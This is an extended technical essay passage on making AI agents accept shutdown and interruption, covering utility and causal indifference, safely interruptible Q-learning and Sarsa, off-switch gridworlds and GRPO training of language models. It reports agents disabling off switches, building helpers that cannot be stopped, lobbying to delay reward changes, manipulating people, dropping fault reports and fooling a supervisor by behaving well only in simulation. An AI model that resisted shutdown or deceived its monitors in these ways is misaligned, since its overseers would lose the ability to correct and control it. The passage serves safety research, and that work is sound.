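Engineers who train simulated robots already use a form of this credit, for reasons unrelated to shutdown. A training run can stop because the robot falls over, which is part of the task. It can also stop at a time limit, which developers set because regular restarts give the learner more varied experience. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) argue in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that a learner should treat these cases differently if the task itself has no time limit.

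Many learning algorithms estimate how much a situation is worth by moving their current estimate towards a target, y. After a step that earns reward r and leads to a new situation s′, Pardo and colleagues set the target as follows:

- y = r if the task itself ended the run
- y = r + γv̂(s′) in every other case, including when time ran out

Here γ is the discount factor and v̂(s′) is the learner's current value estimate for the new situation.

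Suppose an agent could keep finishing five tasks an hour indefinitely, earning a reward of 1 for each, with a discount factor γ of 0.99 per hour. The value of its state is 5/(1 − 0.99) = 500. If a drill stops the run and the training code records the stop as an ending, the target for the last hour is 5, and the learner will lower its value estimates for whatever tends to come before a drill. If the code records a cut-off instead, the target is 5 + 0.99 × 500 = 500, the same as without the drill. The value estimate credits the agent with the reward it would have earned. No second term is needed to subtract later reward, because the agent receives none after the cut-off.

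Pardo and colleagues recommend this target for any early stop that the task did not cause, which would include drills. They tested it in a small grid with two goals, worth 50 and 20, a penalty of 1 per move, and a limit of three steps per run. A learner that treated the time limit as the end of the task always went for the nearest goal. With the recommended target, the learner learned to go for the larger reward, even from squares too far away to reach it in three steps. In another test, a simulated one-legged robot trained on runs of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps.

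They also trained a version that knew how much time remained and earned nothing after the limit. It learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain distance, even though it would then fall. This makes sense if the run is really over. An agent that treats a drill as the end of its work has the same reason to neglect whatever comes afterwards.

Later work on simulated walking supports the method. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that crediting time-outs raised total reward by about 10% to 20%. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) lists how time limits are handled among the choices that affect the final policy, and notes that developers often overlook this choice or don't document it. Developers therefore have a reason to label cut-offs correctly even if they aren't worried about resistance.

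The method depends on good value estimates, as Pardo and colleagues point out. If every run starts in the same place and stops at the same time, the learner gets no data on what comes later and can't correct its estimate. They suggest varying the starting points, and varying the times of drills would help for the same reason.

Correct targets are not enough, because they change the training reward but not the recorded score, which may still favour versions that avoid drills. GreaterWrong's *Interruptibility* also notes that a related learning rule changes only what happens after an actual interruption. That rule does not help with an agent that foresees a stop and understands that it has to keep running to reach its goal.

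### Changing the task during a run

Operators may also want to give an agent a new task or restore an older version of its reward. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) extends the credit to such changes. Its example is a robot that hands out over-18 wristbands at the door of a concert and later serves drinks. At the door, the robot loses a point if it asks for identification. Humans check one visitor in a hundred, and the robot also loses a point if they find that it made the wrong decision about a wristband. At the bar, it gains a point for serving someone with a wristband and loses one for serving anyone else.

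Half the visitors are adults, and a visitor's looks indicate their age correctly two times in three. The robot gives everybody a wristband because each extra wristband lets it sell another drink. Its expected score is then 0.99 points per visitor, compared with about 0.50 if it gave wristbands only to people who look adult.

Armstrong and O'Rourke add a correction at the moment the robot moves from the door to the bar:

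C = V*(R) − V(R′)

V*(R) is the most the robot could expect if it kept its old reward R, and V(R′) is what it expects under its new reward R′. The correction cancels whatever the robot would gain at the bar from giving out extra wristbands, so the robot goes back to giving them only to people who look adult. It still serves drinks properly, because by then nothing it does can change the correction.

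*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) applies the same correction to an agent whose operators can upload a new reward at any time. It extends the stop button from *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019). In a simulation, the agent runs a car factory for 25 steps and can make ten cars per step. At first, each petrol car earns 2 points and each electric car earns 1. After the sixth step, the public decides that each petrol car should lose the agent 2 points. The agent can delay this decision by making nine petrol cars instead of ten and using the remaining resources to lobby.

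Without a correction the agent lobbied, and with enough lobbying power it delayed the change for the whole simulation. The corrected agent never lobbied, however effective lobbying was. When the change comes, 19 steps remain. Without discounting, the agent would have earned 380 points from petrol cars in those steps and will now earn 190 from electric ones. The correction adds the missing 190 points, so the agent gains nothing by delaying the change.

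Holtman proves that the corrected agent always takes the action it would take if its current reward were never going to change. The agent therefore has no reason to lobby, but the same property causes most of the method's failures.

### Planning as if no stop will come

An agent credited with what a stopped run would have earned won't plan around a nightly pause, which Orseau and Armstrong wanted a machine to do. Soares and colleagues prove that, until someone presses the shutdown button, such an agent acts exactly like one that believes nobody will press it.

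Suppose a two-hour drill is certain to start at hour 20. At hour 19 the agent can begin a four-hour batch that yields 21 tasks instead of the usual 20, but it must restart the batch if interrupted. The agent compares the totals it would reach if there were no drill, which are 201 with the batch and 200 by working normally, so it starts the batch. The drill interrupts the batch, and the agent loses an hour's work. It delivers only 186 tasks, four fewer than if it had worked normally, but a credit of 15 raises its score to 201, compared with 200 for working normally.

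Holtman found that the corrected agent in the factory also failed to account for the public's upcoming decision. In one version, the agent could pause production for a step to build equipment that raised petrol-car output from 10 to 16. The uncorrected agents invested only when they could at least break even before the decision. The corrected agent invested even at the sixth step and never used the new equipment.

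Holtman compares this to a government agency that goes on granting subsidies until the day a new policy takes effect, even if its staff know that the old policy has failed. The comparison is partly a defence, because a project team that has to plan as if its project will continue has no reason to spend money on lobbying its managers, so the managers stay in control. A few wasted tasks seem acceptable in a two-hour drill on an office agent, but the harm is much greater if a sudden stop can damage machinery or injure someone.

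A stop that the agent cannot influence is easier to handle. Armstrong and O'Rourke show that giving the agent any constant reward whenever the stop happens is then enough, without estimating anything. But this agent also behaves as if the stop were impossible. If it finds out in advance that a stop is certain, it has no reason to do anything well in that run.

The agent can also raise its expected reward by arranging to be shut down after bad luck. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5 points. But it can also build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so E[Rᴺ | H = 1] is 10, and the agent is credited with 10 points when the coin lands tails. It therefore builds the arm, a behavior they call managing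 the news. An agent that can't reach its own button could again do harm so that people press it, this time after any bad luck.

Crediting drilled runs with E[Rᴺ | H = 1], the average over runs that nobody stopped, creates the same bias as deleting them. The policy that triggered drills in half of its failures again scores 88.9% instead of 80%.

Operators can avoid much of the problem by basing each credit on what they knew just before the stop. A run that was already failing when a drill stopped it then gets a failing run's credit. Armstrong's original definition works this way, since it compares only outcomes with the same history. The agent can still gain from a stop if it knows about trouble that the operators haven't noticed, because they will then credit it for a good run.

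### Helpers that nobody can stop

Capable agents may start other programs or write software for machines. The credit removes any reason for an agent to make these programs shut down on command, even if the operators heavily penalize programs that keep running.

Suppose the agent needs six minutes, the time it spends on half a task, to give its helpers a stop function. The operators deduct 1,000 tasks from any drilled run in which a helper keeps working after the stop.

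| | Helpers with a stop function | Helpers without one |
|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed run | 199.5 | 200 |
| Drilled run before the credit | 189.5 | −810 |
| Credit | 10 | 1,010 |
| Drilled run after the credit | 199.5 | 200 |

The credit cancels the whole penalty, so the agent still gains half a task by using helpers that nobody can stop, even if the penalty is a million tasks. Soares and colleagues prove that this holds however small the gain and however bad the outcome if a shutdown occurs.

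Arbital's *Utility indifference* traces the problem to the subtraction of E[Rˢ | H = 0] in the credit. When the agent does something that would make a shutdown go badly, this term falls and the credit rises by the same amount. So an agent that can modify itself has no reason to keep its shutdown function if removing it brings any benefit.

It has no reason to look after the off switch either. Holtman points out that an agent can be indifferent to the signals from its input terminal without being indifferent to the terminal as an object, and may want to take it apart for spare parts. The correction itself is no safer. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that an agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting it. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of the new reward:

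C = V*(R) − (1 − ε)V(R′)

where ε is a small positive number. The agent then expects V*(R) + εV(R′) after the change, so it keeps a small stake in doing well under the new reward. But a small stake is also a small reason to influence the change.

A partial remedy is to penalize neglect in ordinary runs too. If the operators deduct one task from every run with unstoppable helpers, drilled or not, the undisturbed total falls to 199, and the agent does better to spend half a task on the stop function. The credit can't cancel this penalty, because the penalty also lowers Rᴺ. Holtman uses a similar penalty for neglected maintenance. In one version of the factory, the equipment for electric cars breaks at step ten unless the agent interrupts production at step three to prevent it. An agent whose current reward favours petrol cars tends to let the equipment break. A penalty within the current reward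 can correct this, but the operators have to know what the agent might neglect and be able to detect that neglect without a stop.

### Scoring both instructions

Another approach is to drop the credit and give normal work and proper shutdown fixed weights. Arbital considers a rule that gives 75% of the weight to outcomes in which the shutdown button isn't pressed and 25% to outcomes in which it is, whatever the real probability of a press. The agent can still raise its score by choosing when the button is pressed, without making good outcomes any more likely. If an asteroid is probably going to hit the Earth, the agent can commit to pressing the button if the asteroid hits and not otherwise. The asteroid then misses in every outcome without a press, and those outcomes get 75% of the weight.

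Taylor (2016), in *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, describes a version that closes this loophole. A hidden three-sided die has a very small chance of blocking the button and an equal chance of pressing it by itself. Otherwise the button works normally. The agent's reward counts only in the first two cases, for normal work if the die blocked the button and for shutting down if the die pressed it. The agent can't see the die, so it has to behave well in both cases. Pushing or guarding the button makes no difference in either case, so the agent has no reason to do it.

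Carey and Everitt write this rule, which they call causal indifference, without the die. The agent chooses the policy that maximises

E[Rᴺ | do(H = 1)] + E[Rˢ | do(H = 0)]

The expression do(H = 1) means that someone sets the instruction to "carry on" from outside, leaving everything before it unchanged. E[Rᴺ | H = 1] instead averages Rᴺ over the cases in which nobody ordered a stop. An agent can influence which cases those are, as it did with the coin, but not an instruction set from outside.

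This fixes the problem with helpers. Let Rˢ be 0 if everything stops and −1,000 if any helper keeps running. The agent's total is 199.5 + 0 = 199.5 with a stop function and 200 − 1,000 = −800 without one. No other term rises to offset the penalty, so the agent gives up half a task to include the stop function. The agent also prepares for drills if Rˢ counts the work it delivers in a drilled run, because working normally then gives 200 + 190 = 390, while the batch gives 201 + 186 = 387.

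Operators can approximate the two terms with a real experiment in which a random draw that the agent cannot influence decides which runs have a drill. They average the normal reward over the runs without a drill and the shutdown reward over the runs with one, and add the two averages. They have to exclude runs stopped for any other reason from both averages, or the agent can influence the comparison again.

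Armstrong and O'Rourke offer two related methods that tie the reward to something the agent can't affect. The first bases the reward on what would have happened under a default policy. The concert robot earns its point for a drink if the visitor would have had a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's identification. The second counts only visitors whom a human checks at random. Under both methods, the robot gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes to be adults. The second method suits drills better, because operators can observe a random check but have to model a default policy.

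Taylor's first objection to causal indifference is that the agent will make bad bets. It cares only about the rare cases in which the die controls the button, and in those cases people's intentions don't affect whether the button goes down. If operators announce a drill for noon, the agent will still bet as if the outcome were a coin toss.

The second objection is more serious. When the die blocks the button, people may press it, see that nothing happens, and try to stop the agent by other means, such as bombs. That would reduce the agent's normal reward, so the agent has a reason to make sure in advance that people won't resist when the button fails, perhaps by manipulating them.

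Holtman's credit ran into a similar problem in a second version of the factory, where people would eventually disable the agent's petrol equipment if it kept making petrol cars after the public's decision. The agent bases the correction on its estimate of what it would have earned by carrying on with its old reward after the decision. In that imagined future people attack the factory, so the correction is too small and the agent has reason to delay the decision. It lobbied when one lobbying action could delay people by 0.4 to 0.8 of a step, but not when the delay was 0.3 or less, or 1 or more. Holtman finds it encouraging that the incentive disappears in more powerful agents. This is less reassuring if, as seems likely, it disappears because a powerful agent in the imagined future can use lobbying to hold off the attack, which brings the correction back up.

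An agent can exploit either way of estimating what a stopped run would have earned. If operators use runs in which nobody ordered a stop, the agent can gain by arranging when the orders come. If they instead imagine that the order was given but had no effect, it can gain by weakening people's response to disobedience. Operators can largely avoid both problems by timing drills randomly, because they can then compare drilled runs with runs that the random draw didn't select.

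### Keeping people informed

Neither kind of indifference gives an agent a reason to tell people what they need to know. Carey and Everitt show this with a stricter standard, which they call shutdown instructability. It has three conditions:

1. **Obedience.** The agent and all its helpers shut down whenever someone tells it to: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, where S = 0 means that everything has stopped.
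2. **Vigilance.** The agent makes sure that the human asks for shutdown whenever, on the information the human has, letting it continue would be worse than stopping it.
3. **Caution.** The human can always shut the agent down without ending up worse off than a neutral baseline: E[U with S = 0] ≥ 0, where U is the human's own utility.

The third condition rules out an agent that obeys every order but makes itself indispensable, for instance by holding the only copy of a company's passwords. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent meeting all three conditions has an expected value of at least zero for the human.

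They compare this with an agent that simply shuts down whenever that is best for the human, whether or not anyone asks. Their example is a chatbot that manipulates its user, works out what the user really wants, and then does the opposite of what the user says. It may serve the user's wishes perfectly, but if the user changes and now mainly wants it to obey, it does worse than no chatbot. An obedient agent that ensures vigilance still does at least as well as shutdown after such a change, provided the change doesn't make the user less vigilant.

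Utility indifference meets only a weaker version of the standard, in which the agent obeys the orders that actually arise, and only under strong assumptions. One assumption is that the agent will still be able to obey no matter what it did earlier, which is false if it has built helpers that can't be stopped. Causal indifference requires only that some obedient policy exist, and it can meet the full standard. But for both methods, Carey and Everitt have to assume that an agent with no interest in influencing the instruction will leave people vigilant.

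They give an example in which this assumption is false. A person is equally likely to want an AI on or off, and the AI earns a small bonus for manipulating that person. A manipulated person may want the AI off but fail to say so, which results in a loss of 4. Under both schemes, the AI chooses to manipulate. The person's average result is then −1/4, worse than the 0 they would get from an AI that always shut down.

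The office agent could also fail in a more ordinary way, by no longer reporting faults. Suppose writing fault reports takes it half a task per run. Under causal indifference, both terms fix the instruction in advance, so it doesn't matter what the operators know when they give it. Dropping the reports raises the first term from 199.5 to 200 and leaves the second unchanged. Utility indifference also favours dropping them. The agent does this to save half a task, not to avoid being stopped, but the operators still lose information that might have led them to stop it. That does little harm to a drill, since a random draw can set its time, but much more to a stop for cause, which depends on someone noticing that something is wrong.

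Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximises the ordinary reward subject to all three conditions. If any policy can meet the standard, the one this algorithm produces does so by construction. But vigilance and caution both refer to what is really good for the human, and Carey and Everitt acknowledge that developers who could specify that could build an agent to pursue it directly. They suggest approximations, such as training agents to explain the consequences of their plans, or favouring actions with small or reversible effects. Obedience is easier to test. In a randomly timed drill, operators order a stop for reasons unrelated to the agent's conduct, as do(H = 0) describes, and then check whether everything has stopped.

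## Learning rules that disregard interruptions

To credit a stopped run, operators have to estimate what the policy would have earned. Some reinforcement learning algorithms make a similar estimate during ordinary training. The main example is Q-learning. Orseau and Armstrong proved that, under certain conditions, Q-learning eventually learns the same behaviour whether or not people interrupt it. They also showed that a small change gives a related algorithm, Sarsa, the same property. But the result depends on how the training data record an interruption, and it doesn't carry over easily to the methods that developers use on language models.

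### An interruption as a change of policy

The warehouse robot stayed indoors because its training data treated shutdowns as part of the outdoor environment, like rain. Orseau and Armstrong propose leaving the task unchanged and temporarily changing the agent's actions. During an interruption, the agent follows an interruption policy, which might make it stand still or back away from a cliff. The learning algorithm treats standing still as the agent's own decision. Standing still outdoors earns no reward, which gives the agent a reason to avoid standing still but not to avoid going outdoors.

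An interruption scheme has three parts:

- I(s) is a number between 0 and 1 that says whether situation s calls for an interruption. It might be 1 whenever someone has pressed the stop button.
- θ is an upper limit on the probability that the agent responds to such a call.
- π_INT is the interruption policy.

The interruption operator, INT, combines these with the agent's own policy π. If π(a | s) is the probability that π chooses action a in situation s, then

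INT(π)(a | s) = θI(s) × π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θI(s)) × π(a | s)

When someone presses the button and θ is 0.9, the agent follows the interruption policy nine times out of ten and its own policy otherwise. Both I and θ are part of the agent and describe how it responds to the button, not how often people press it.

Orseau and Armstrong call a policy safely interruptible if, despite all the interruptions during its training, it comes to act as well as possible for a world in which nobody interrupts it again. Let hₜ be everything that has happened up to step t, interruptions included. Let V(π, hₜ) be the value of following π from then on without interruption, and let π* be the best policy for the uninterrupted task. The requirement is

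V(π*, hₜ) − V(π, hₜ) → 0 as t → ∞

This must hold for every choice of I and π_INT, with some sequence of θ that rises to 1. A weaker version requires only that the gap, averaged over time, shrink to zero.

An agent that receives an exact credit also acts as if no stop will come, so the two approaches share a weakness. Neither agent prepares for a stop it knows is coming.

### Two states and a discount of 0.5

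Orseau and Armstrong use a small example to show that the best policy for an agent that people interrupt may not be safely interruptible. The agent starts in state s₁, and the discount factor is 0.5.

- In s₁, action b earns 0.9 and leaves the agent in s₁.
- In s₁, action a earns 1 and takes the agent to s₂.
- In s₂, action a earns 1 again, but operators sometimes interrupt the agent there and force it to take b, which earns nothing.

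Without interruptions, the agent does best by always choosing a, which is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. If operators interrupt it in s₂ at least half the time, the same policy is worth at most

1 + 0.5 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) + 0.25 × 2 = 1.75

The last term assumes that no more interruptions follow, so the true value may be lower. Always choosing b has a value of 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8 and keeps the agent in s₁, where nobody interrupts it.

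An agent that maximises the reward it actually receives will therefore stay in s₁. If the interruptions then stop, it will keep earning 1.8 when it could earn 2. This gap never closes, so the agent is not safely interruptible. The agent that always chooses a is safely interruptible, but it earns 1.75 or less while the interruptions last. An owner who keeps whichever version has the higher total will keep the one that avoids s₂, so a fair score is still needed even with a safe learning rule.

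### Q-learning, Sarsa and Safe Sarsa

Q-learning and Sarsa both keep a table of estimates. The entry Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then carries on. After a step that earns r and leads to state s′, the algorithm moves the entry part of the way towards a target:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × target

The learning rate α sets the size of the move. The algorithms differ only in the target. The last column of the table shows the target for choosing a in s₁ when operators then force the agent to take b in s₂.

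| Algorithm | Target | Next action a′ | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | r + γ max Q(s′, a′) | The action with the highest estimate | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 |
| Sarsa | r + γ Q(s′, a′) | The action the agent really takes next | 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 |
| Safe Sarsa | r + γ Q(s′, a′) | An action drawn from the agent's own policy | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 |

The example assumes that the estimates are already correct for the uninterrupted task. Under this assumption, action a in s₂ is worth 2 and action b is worth 1, because b earns nothing immediately but lets the agent earn 0.5 × 2 afterwards.

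Interruptions affect Sarsa through a′, the next action. When operators force b, Sarsa uses the low value of b to update the value of the step that led to s₂. If this happens half the time, the average target for a is 1.75, less than the 1.8 for staying in s₁, so the agent learns to avoid s₂. Q-learning uses the value of the best action available in s₂, regardless of what the agent did there. Safe Sarsa draws a′ from the agent's own policy, which chooses a except when exploring.

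Q-learning still learns from the forced action. It correctly records that b earns nothing in s₂, but this doesn't affect its estimate of the value of entering s₂ as long as a better action is available there.

Q-learning is off-policy because it can learn about the best policy while the agent follows another one. Sarsa is on-policy because it learns the value of the policy the agent follows, including any interruptions.

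### What the guarantee requires

The proofs cover agents that keep a separate estimate for each action in each state. There must be finitely many states and actions, the agent must be able to reach any state from any other, and rewards must be bounded. The learning rates must shrink, but slowly enough that later experience can still correct early mistakes. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often while it gradually stops exploring.

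Frequent interruptions can prevent this exploration. If the agent obeyed every call to stop in some state, it would never learn the value of its own actions there, and Q-learning would have no evidence for its estimate of the best one. Orseau and Armstrong therefore keep θ below 1. In one of their schedules, at the nth visit to a state, the agent explores with probability c/√n and obeys a call to stop with probability 1 − c′/√n, where c and c′ are constants no greater than 1.

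With both constants at 1, the agent has a one in ten chance of ignoring a call to stop at its 100th visit to a state, and a one in a hundred chance at its 10,000th. The chance that it both ignores a call and explores at its nth visit is 1/√n × 1/√n = 1/n. These chances add up to infinity, as the proof requires, but very slowly. If every visit brings a call to stop, the agent can expect to explore only about 14 times in its first million visits.

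Operators can hardly accept a stop button designed to fail one time in ten, at least when they stop the agent for cause. For drills, they may be able to avoid the need for such failures by leaving the button out of what the learner observes. An hour with a drill then counts as the same situation as an ordinary working hour, and the agent can learn the value of its own actions from the hours without drills. This works only if drills don't always fall in the same situations.

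The guarantee also holds only in the limit. It does not specify when the effect of past interruptions will become small, and an agent may resist drills until then.

Orseau and Armstrong extend the weaker version of safe interruptibility to an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer program could generate. The agent finds the first program on a list that fits everything it has seen and follows the best policy for that program, with bursts of random exploration. They present it as a counterexample to the idea that a superintelligent agent must resist shutdown, and it does show that great learning ability doesn't by itself imply resistance. But nobody could build this agent, and it relies on the same device of sometimes ignoring the call to stop.

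### The off-switch gridworld

Leike and colleagues tested the theory on the small grid described earlier, in which one tile has a 50% chance of freezing the agent and a button on a longer route disables the tile. The grid represents a warehouse with a narrow corridor, where people often have to switch a robot off to keep it from hitting workers. They trained two neural-network agents, Rainbow and A2C, for a million steps each. Rainbow is an elaborate form of Q-learning, while A2C is a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy directly to make actions that led to high reward more likely.

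As the theory predicts, A2C learned to press the button and Rainbow did not. But Rainbow's result depended on which move was recorded when the agent was interrupted. The environment freezes the agent by replacing its chosen move, left, with a move up into a wall. Leike and colleagues had to change their code so that Rainbow learned from the move up. Otherwise Rainbow would have recorded that moving left from that tile often gets the agent nowhere, which would have created an incentive to press the button.

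Operators of office agents would have to solve the same problem. If they stop an agent by suspending its program, the log contains a gap or a failed command instead of a substitute action. A learner that treats the gap as the result of the agent's last action will learn from the interruption, even if it uses Q-learning.

The hidden score leaves out frozen runs, so it barely reflects whether an agent resists interruption, which is what the grid is meant to test. Pressing the button lowers the score only from 42 to 38, while an agent that never reaches the goal scores far lower without resisting interruption at all.

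Recent results for language models show how misleading the hidden score can be. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four models the grid as text, without explaining the goal, the rewards or the tiles, and limited runs to 50 steps. GPT-4.1-mini had a hidden score of about −46, which means it wandered until time ran out in almost every run. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had a hidden score of 41.3, close to the maximum, and an ordinary reward of −1.6. These figures fit a model that takes the direct route and freezes about half the time, since 0.5 × 42 + 0.5 × (−50) = −4. Qwen's hidden score makes it look almost perfectly indifferent to interruption, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the freezing tile, marked I, for an item to collect, and when it froze it concluded that it had picked the item up.

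Models that know how the grid works may behave differently. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the layout and an account of what its actions do, but no safety goal. It took the longer route through the button, even when it could reflect on its rewards between rounds. It switched to the direct route only when it also received a warning each time it stepped on the button. Nobody trained the model on the grid, so it chose the longer route through planning, which a safe learning rule wouldn't have prevented.

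### Interruptions and self-damage

Orseau and Armstrong's result concerns one kind of override. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, generalise it to any process that changes an agent's actions between choice and execution. They call their model a modified-action Markov decision process. It adds one element to the usual description of a task:

P_A(a | π, s)

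This is the probability that an agent with policy π carries out action a in state s. In an ordinary task it equals π(a | s). It can also represent a human override, a worn motor, or a supervisor who inspects the whole policy before letting it act.

Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways an agent can get around such changes. It can steer towards states where the changes affect it less, for instance by disabling an off switch. Or it can shape its policy so that the changes don't apply, for instance by looking harmless to an inspector. They show that the quantity a learning algorithm uses determines which of these it has an incentive to do.

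| Algorithm | What it learns from | Steers away from changes? | Shapes its policy to escape them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best next action | No | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | A next action drawn from its own policy | No | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | The next action carried out | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | The total reward of a whole policy | Yes | Yes |

Virtual Sarsa uses the same idea as Safe Sarsa, and empirical Sarsa is ordinary Sarsa. An evolution strategy tries variations of a policy and moves towards those that score well. Leike and colleagues had attributed their results to the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, because it learns on-policy and still ignores interruptions.

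Langlois and Everitt trained all four algorithms on the off-switch grid for 100 million steps, with 15 independent runs of each. They checked whether the trained policy headed for the button instead of using the hidden score. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa usually left the off switch alone, while empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled it. Virtual Sarsa's probability of disabling it rose again near the end of training. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to instability from a fixed learning rate, since individual runs kept switching between strategies.

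They also built a test for the second kind of evasion. An agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and the environment reverses its choice 10% of the time. Doing the task properly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. A supervisor simulates the agent's policy before letting it act in reality. If the policy exploits the flaw in simulation, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives a penalty of 3.

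Q-learning and virtual Sarsa chose to act in reality, tried to exploit the flaw and had the task aborted, averaging 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1 = −2.6. Empirical Sarsa retreated to the simulation and exploited the flaw there, averaging 0.6. The evolution strategy behaved properly in simulation and exploited the flaw in reality, averaging 2.7. An honest policy would have averaged 1.8. Langlois and Everitt consider the lowest-scoring agents arguably the best, because their failures reveal the flaw in the reward to the supervisor. An owner who selected on the score would choose the evolution strategy, which deceived the supervisor.

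Agents that ignore changes to their actions also ignore damage to themselves. Another grid by Leike and colleagues puts a flask of whisky on the way to a goal worth 50. Drinking it earns 5, but from then on 90% of the agent's actions are exploratory, mostly random moves, and it struggles to reach the goal. Q-learning drinks the whisky. It values the position after the flask by the best actions available there, although the agent will rarely manage to carry them out. Langlois and Everitt found the same pattern in a smaller version of the grid:

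| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

No algorithm behaved well in both grids, because none distinguishes a legitimate override from damage. The designer can sometimes make the distinction in the training record, which should show the action the agent carried out for an interruption and the action it intended for damage. Recording the intended action makes the failure part of the environment, so Q-learning learns to avoid it. The designer has to know in advance which changes to the agent's actions are legitimate. The method also works only if the change depends on what the policy would do in the current state, so it can't represent a supervisor who examines the whole policy.

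For an office agent, the distinction would be between a drill and a crash that the agent caused by filling its own disk. Both stop work for an hour, but only the drill should leave the agent's estimates unchanged.

### Several learners and a virtual world

When several agents learn together, each can learn from interruptions to the others, as Bob's car did when it followed Adam's too closely. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore use a different definition, dynamic safe interruptibility. It requires that interruptions still allow enough exploration and that, for a given situation and action, they don't affect how an agent updates its estimates. It doesn't require the agent to end up with the best policy, since that depends on what the other agents do.

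Q-learning meets this definition if every agent can see what all the others did, but fails if each agent sees only its own actions. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove this with a game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a point if they match. Interruptions force the first agent to play 0 and the second to play 1. The first agent then learns that 0 seldom earns a point, because it can't see that the second agent was made to play 1. If it could see the second agent's actions, it would learn that 0 earns a point whenever both agents play it. Telling the agents when an interruption has occurred, so that they can drop those steps, solves the problem, as described earlier.

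Exploration also becomes harder with more agents. If three agents each obey nine in ten calls to stop, and all three are called at the same time, they all remain free to act only once in a thousand times. El Mhamdi and colleagues do not settle what happens when neural networks replace the tables. They suspect that a network may overfit to the states that interruptions push the agents into, and suggest training more often on data from long uninterrupted stretches.

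Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, instead hide the interruption from the agent. When someone presses the button, the agent's sensors and controls switch to a simulation, where it keeps working and earning reward while a person moves the real robot to safety. When the interruption ends, a frozen copy of the agent steers the robot back to work. The learning copy stays in the simulation until the robot reaches a state with the highest reward the agent has ever seen.

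They tested this on a grid where a Q-learning agent earns 10 points per step in a goal cell and loses 1 point per step elsewhere, in trials of 1,000 steps. The agent needs three steps to reach the goal, so an undisturbed trial earns 997 × 10 − 3 = 9,967. With an ordinary button, the agent learned to disable the button first and earned 9,945, equivalent to two extra steps away from the goal. With the simulation, it left the button alone and recorded the full 9,967, although the robot spent 263 steps away from the goal or on its way back.

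Q-learning probably learned to disable the ordinary button because the learner recorded the operator's remote control as something that happened to the robot, rather than as the robot's own moves. If so, this is another case in which the guarantee failed because of how the data was recorded.

The frozen copy can also affect whether the agent disables the button. When Riedl and Harrison returned control to the learning agent at once, it had to walk back to the goal and lost reward on the way. It still didn't disable the button in the original layout, but it did so every time in another layout that had no penalty for steps outside the goal.

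The simulation is a form of credit, and it has to be accurate for the same reason. The agent has a reason to seek interruptions if work is easier in the simulation than in reality, and to avoid them if it is harder. Riedl and Harrison offer no guarantee for an agent that can inspect and change its own code. A convincing simulation of an office, with its colleagues and outside websites, would also be much harder to build than a copy of a grid.

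### Policy-gradient training of language models

Developers don't usually train language models with Q-learning. In the usual loop, which Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the model writes answers, a reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights. Policy-gradient methods make the choices in a high-scoring answer more likely and those in a low-scoring answer less likely. Orseau and Armstrong said it was unclear whether methods that search directly for a good policy could easily be made safely interruptible.

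The obstacle is that these methods learn from the reward a run actually earned. Basic Q-learning uses one step of actual reward plus an estimate of the best that could follow. Some versions use several steps of actual reward, which speeds up learning. Leike and colleagues turned off multi-step rewards in Rainbow because, with three steps, the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky. It was learning from what happened after its actions were changed, and interruptions could affect learning in the same way. A policy-gradient method that scores whole runs uses actual reward through to the end.

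One such method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), is common in language-model training. It makes several attempts at the same task and compares each score with the rest of the group:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes a run's choices more likely. Suppose two runs of the office agent allow a drill and score 190, and two others obstruct it and score 199. The average is 194.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, so the advantages are −1 and +1. Scores of 10 and 199 would give the same advantages. When the runs don't differ in any other way, GRPO therefore reinforces obstruction as strongly as it would reinforce a large improvement in the work.

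Leaving forced actions out of the update is a partial fix, since the policy didn't choose them. But the actions before the drill still receive the lower score, so the policy learns to avoid whatever leads to drills. Operators would also have to replace the lost part of the score with an estimate, which has the same problems as the credit. GRPO doesn't produce a value estimate they could use for this, but they could use the average score of undrilled attempts at the same task.

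Operators can also reweight the runs, as described earlier. If each run has a 10% chance of a drill, and the drill forces actions that the policy would never choose, drilled runs get a weight of zero and undrilled runs get a weight of 1/0.9, or about 1.11. But a policy can gain if the operators use the wrong probabilities. For example, if they assume a 10% chance for every run but one policy has found a way to prevent drills, all of its runs get a weight of 1.11, while a tenth of a compliant policy's runs get a weight of zero. If the agent can't influence the random draw, operators can prevent this by removing every run that the draw selected, even if the agent blocked the drill.

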